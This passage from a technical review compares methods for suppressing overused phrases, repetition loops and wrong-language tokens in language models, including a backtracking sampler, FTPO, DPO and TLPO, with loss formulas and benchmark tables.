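where $f$ is its frequency in the model's writing or in human writing. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The ratio is so large partly because the name hardly ever occurs in human text. Longer patterns also stood out, such as "heart hammered ribs" (without the small words in between), at 1,192 times the human rate.

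The researchers banned the patterns with the highest ratios. Their 2,000-entry list for Gemma had 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. Each model needs its own list, although some entries recur on almost every list. "Flickered" was among the most overused words in 66 of the 67 models they examined.

### Banning tokens and backtracking

The simplest remedy is to block the first token of a banned word. But if a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", this also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". The text-adventure game AI Dungeon dropped its banned-words feature partly for this reason. Its *What happened to Banned Words?* explains that a ban on "car" could miss the capitalised form and suppress "cartoon" and "scar". The company now recommends prompt instructions that describe the story the user wants, but it gives no measurements.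 In tests by Paech and colleagues, token banning with 8,000 patterns cut Gemma's writing-quality score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100.

Their own sampler waits until a complete banned pattern has appeared. It then goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}}\cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The setting $s$ runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (in effect a total ban). The sampler also excludes any token whose probability is too small a fraction of the most likely token's.

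Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, $s$ is 0.2 and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model assigns "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only 5% as likely. If the cut-off is 10%, "Tapestry" remains the only candidate, so the sampler selects it. The ban therefore allows a listed word when there is no good alternative, which limits over-suppression. With $s$ at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed them in response to explicit requests.

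At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern and slightly improved the writing. However, the model has to rewrite the text that the sampler discards, which reduced the text generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, partly because their software only checks for patterns after generating a whole chunk of text. Training instead takes extra compute only once.

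### How a backtrack becomes a training pair

Each time the sampler backtracks, it produces a training example. Suppose Gemma has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and continues with "Elara". The text so far becomes the prompt, "Elara" becomes the rejected token, and the plausible alternatives, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", become the chosen tokens. No person or judge model has to label anything. The chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, so they can't differ in length or tone as whole responses do.

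When the unwanted output is a phrase, the rejected token is only the phrase's first token. In "voice barely above a whisper", it would be "voice", which also has harmless uses. Training lowers the probability of "voice" in contexts where the phrase came next, so it should do less damage than banning the token, but some of those harmless uses may become rarer too.

Final token preference optimization (FTPO), the researchers' training method, has a loss with three parts. Let $y[j]$ be the model's score, or logit, for token $j$. If $C$ is the set of chosen tokens, $r$ the rejected token and $\Delta_c = y[c] - y[r]$ the gap between them, the first part is

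$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c\in C} w_c\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c\in C} w_c}$$

The weight $w_c$ is $(m-\Delta_c)/m$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. It reaches zero once the chosen token leads by the target gap $m$, after which that token no longer affects this part of the loss.

The next two parts hold the model near the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\big(|y[j]-y_{\text{ref}}[j]|-\tau,\,0\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\big(y[j]-y_{\text{ref}}[j]\big)^2$$

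$T$ contains the chosen and rejected tokens, whose scores can move by up to $\tau$ without penalty. $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary, whose scores incur a penalty for any movement. Training minimises the first part plus a weighted sum of the other two.

Suppose "Elara" starts with a score 4 points above "Nadia", which makes it 55 times as likely, and $m$ is 2. FTPO stops pushing once "Nadia" leads by 2 points, a change of 6 in the gap. DPO has no such stopping point, so with a margin of 6 on the same two tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, it would still push at 71% of its initial strength.

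The last part of the loss also limits displacement by penalizing changes to the scores of tokens outside the pair. It penalizes changes in scores rather than probabilities because the probabilities of other tokens have to rise when "Elara" becomes rare, and that rise is harmless. The penalty applies only at the position where the pattern began, so the model's predictions can still change elsewhere in the text.

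### FTPO and DPO on the same pairs

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods. GPT-5 judged the writing quality of 1,000 stories per model, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that of much longer stories, about 30,000 tokens each. Lexical diversity measures how varied the words and phrases are, with the untreated model set to 100.

| Treatment | Patterns on the list | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity |
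|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

DPO used the same final-token pairs, so the gap comes from the loss rather than the data. Part of the gap may arise because FTPO uses several chosen tokens at once, while DPO updates only one per example. Single-token pairs don't prevent degradation by themselves, since DPO with 8,000 patterns reduced Gemma's lexical diversity by a quarter. The researchers did not run DPO on whole stories, so the experiment doesn't show how much the single-token pairs helped.

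DPO's settings account for some of its poor results. Both methods trained until the model favoured the chosen token in 85% of pairs. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, DPO's writing deteriorated sharply once that share passed about 40%, while FTPO could reach nearly 100% with little harm. The main comparison therefore trained DPO well past the point where its writing starts to deteriorate. Its β of 0.1 was also too low for this task. At β = 1, DPO lost less than 1% in quality and removed 74.7% of banned patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO on the same data. An operator who tunes DPO can expect weaker suppression than with FTPO, but not the severe loss of quality shown in the table.

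FTPO also depends on its safeguards. The researchers trained Gemma on 10,000 examples, changing one setting at a time, and stopped training early if the model favoured the chosen tokens in 95% of the examples.

| FTPO setting | Writing quality | Banned patterns removed | Change in rejected token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% | −3.9 |
| Target gap of 16 instead of 2 | 19.6 | 98.2% | −7.0 |
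| No penalty on chosen and rejected tokens | 39.7 | 94.5% | −8.3 |
| Penalty eight times as strong | 69.7 | 55.9% | −1.5 |

With the large target gap, the model began repeating single words. Without the penalty on the pair's tokens, the chosen tokens gained only about 0.3 points relative to the rest of the vocabulary, compared with 1.5 by default. The probability taken from "Elara" would then go mostly to tokens that nobody had selected as good alternatives.

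On other models, FTPO removed 89.5% of 1,000 unwanted patterns from Mistral Small's writing but only 66.4% from Llama 3.3 70B's. Llama became repetitive under ordinary FTPO training, so the researchers trained only its output matrix, which turns the last hidden vector into token scores.

They did not test prompting. They assert that telling a model to avoid banned vocabulary "has limited efficacy" and cite Castricato and colleagues, who found that OpenHermes models without further training did not follow the rule in their prompt. This is weak evidence about Gemma 3, whose 4B version followed the ban in nine out of ten Taboo descriptions. A prompt listing 2,000 patterns would be long and would mention every pattern the model should avoid, but an instruction to choose unusual names and avoid stock phrases would be easy to try.

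### The token that starts a loop

At Liquid AI, Paech and others used FTPO against repetition loops. Their program counts a passage as a loop if it repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters. The rejected token is the first token of the first repeat, and the chosen tokens are up to 20 plausible alternatives at that point.

Loops in an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model most often started with "the", "So", "Alternatively" or "Wait". A reasoning model needs these words, and suppressing them too strongly made its reasoning worse, so the researchers limited how far a few common tokens could dominate the training data. After training, the share of answers with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. For Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% when the software always picked the most likely token. Scores on other benchmarks rose because loops less often kept the models from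 finishing their answers.

Training worked best when it stopped early, once the chosen tokens led in about 35% of examples. Longer training often created new loops. Even a successful first round could expose other tokens that started loops elsewhere, so the researchers sometimes generated new data and trained again.

### Where a reply changes language

Wrong-language replies often have a clear starting point too. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the places where Qwen3-8B slipped into another language during translation. A token in the right language was among the three most likely in 99.3% of these places. But the wrong-language token ranked first in 56.7% of them, so always picking the most likely token would not have prevented those errors.

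Their remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small added network reads the model's last hidden vector and predicts which families of script may come next, and the software blocks Chinese, Japanese or Latin characters if their family isn't among those predicted. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, this cut the share of translations with stray Latin text from 4.4% to 0.4%. The network can still allow "Python" or "iPhone" in an Arabic reply, where a blanket ban on Latin letters would be harmful. But it treats all Latin-script languages as one family, so it can't keep English words out of a French reply.

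Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, trained on whole responses instead. For each of about 10,000 Korean prompts, they used a Korean reply as the preferred response and an English version of it as the rejected one. They compared ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, with SFT alone and DPO. The table shows the percentage of OLMo 2 7B's replies in which more than 90% of sentences were almost entirely Korean.

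| Temperature | Untreated | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.0 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 99.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

ORPO did no better than SFT, so the rejected responses seem not to have improved the model's output. They did affect its loss on existing text, where the gap between Korean and mixed-language replies was wider after ORPO than after any other method. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the penalty, but an operator cares about the replies the model generates, and SFT had already nearly eliminated language mixing in those.

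DPO may have done worse because its rejected responses were English from the first word. Most of their tokens follow other English text, so they provide little information about the point at which a Korean sentence goes wrong. The researchers did not test this explanation. DPO also ran with a different optimiser and batch size, which may also have affected the result.

### Token-level policy optimization

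Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used token-level policy optimization (TLPO) to train four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters at the point where a reply switches to the wrong language. The model writes a reply, and a program looks for the first token in the wrong language. If there is none, training skips the reply. Otherwise, the program takes the 16 most likely tokens at that position, has the model continue each one for three more tokens, and checks whether the result is in the right language. It needs the extra tokens because some characters take several tokens to write.

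Each candidate $i$ then gets an advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely:

$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i-\mu)}{Z}$$

Here $p_i$ is the candidate's probability, $R_i$ is its reward for being in the right language, and $\mu$ is the candidates' average reward weighted by probability. $Z$ scales the advantages so their absolute values sum to 1. Suppose a Korean reply is about to switch to Ukrainian, and consider only three candidates, a Ukrainian token at 50% and two Korean ones at 30% and 10%. Their advantages are −0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The update also limits the size of each step and penalises movement away from the reference model.

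Choo and colleagues weight by probability to preserve the relative probabilities of the valid tokens, but the likelier Korean token gets the larger push, so the update slightly strengthens the model's existing preference for it. The weighting still preserved accuracy best in their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points with four candidates and by less than one point with 16 or more.

The experiments compared TLPO with SFT, DPO and ORPO in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The pass rate is the percentage of replies with no wrong-language words, and accuracy is the average over ten tests of general ability. English words were acceptable in the main setting but counted as errors in the strict setting.

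| Treatment | Pass rate | Accuracy | Strict pass rate | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68 | 58.35 | 63.27 | 58.24 |
| SFT | 99.14 | 50.71 | 47.20 | 50.71 |
| DPO | 98.31 | 55.94 | 72.73 | 54.60 |
| ORPO | 97.27 | 55.12 | 69.75 | 54.61 |
| TLPO | 99.19 | 58.08 | 77.59 | 56.17 |

TLPO's advantage over DPO in accuracy comes almost entirely from one of the 16 combinations of model and language. When DPO trained Qwen3-8B for Japanese, accuracy fell from 67.8 to 34.4. Without that combination, DPO and TLPO both average 57.4, compared with 57.7 for the untreated models. TLPO was more reliable than DPO, but usually no better at preserving accuracy. It did suppress errors better on Gemma 3 4B, where it raised the pass rate from 95.6% to 98.6%, while DPO raised it only to 96.2%.

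The researchers also tried GRPO with a reward of +1 for a clean reply and −1 for one with an error. This training led three of the four models to write shorter replies, which have fewer places where an error can occur.

### What the negative examples added

In the main setting, SFT's pass rate was only 0.05 points below TLPO's, so wrong-language examples were not necessary to keep replies in the right language. TLPO preserved accuracy, however, while SFT lost almost eight points. SFT imitated answers from a public dataset, whereas TLPO, DPO and ORPO used the model's own output. Imitating unfamiliar answers could explain SFT's loss of accuracy even if the lack of negative examples played no part. To separate these two possible causes, the researchers would have to run SFT on the model's own error-free replies, which they had already collected as chosen responses for DPO.

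SFT's accuracy scores are identical in both settings, so the researchers apparently tested the same SFT models under a new rule. A simpler explanation for SFT's low strict pass rate is that nothing in its procedure removed English words from the answers, whereas the other methods used a detector that treated English as an error. Filtering the SFT answers with that detector might have helped as much as adding negative examples.

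Neither Choo and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared training with a prompt, although few-shot prompting had already worked well against some wrong-language replies.

### Outputs without a first token

Single-token training suits any unwanted output whose start a program can find, such as a banned word, an em dash, a repeated line or a change of script. It could also suit invented tool calls, since a program can find where a tool's name stops matching any available tool. The alternative tokens still need checking. If Nike's chatbot has written "For a roomier fit, try", the most likely alternatives to "Adidas" may be other competitors.

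A forbidden topic usually has no single token where it begins. A conversation can drift towards a rival's shoes for several sentences before the chatbot names one, if it ever does. A condescending tone can come from the whole reply. If the chatbot gives a shoe's weight as 250 grams and the real weight is 310, the false claim does start at one token, but a program can find that token only if it has the true weight. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that TLPO is hard to apply to general correctness or helpfulness because the errors are often spread across the response.

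For these outputs, a trainer can keep whole responses and weight their tokens differently. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) scores the tokens in wrong answers and has DPO penalise the most harmful ones more heavily. Dutulescu and colleagues compare each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen responses, and give the token a lower weight if making it more likely would also make the chosen responses more likely. Their formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so it reduces the penalty on all rejected tokens and can't concentrate it on one.

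With these weights, Olmo 3 7B scored an average of 0.97 points higher than with DPO across 11 benchmarks. It also kept improving at low values of β, where its performance with DPO deteriorated sharply. The benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, so they don't test whether the weights would help suppress a topic or a tone.
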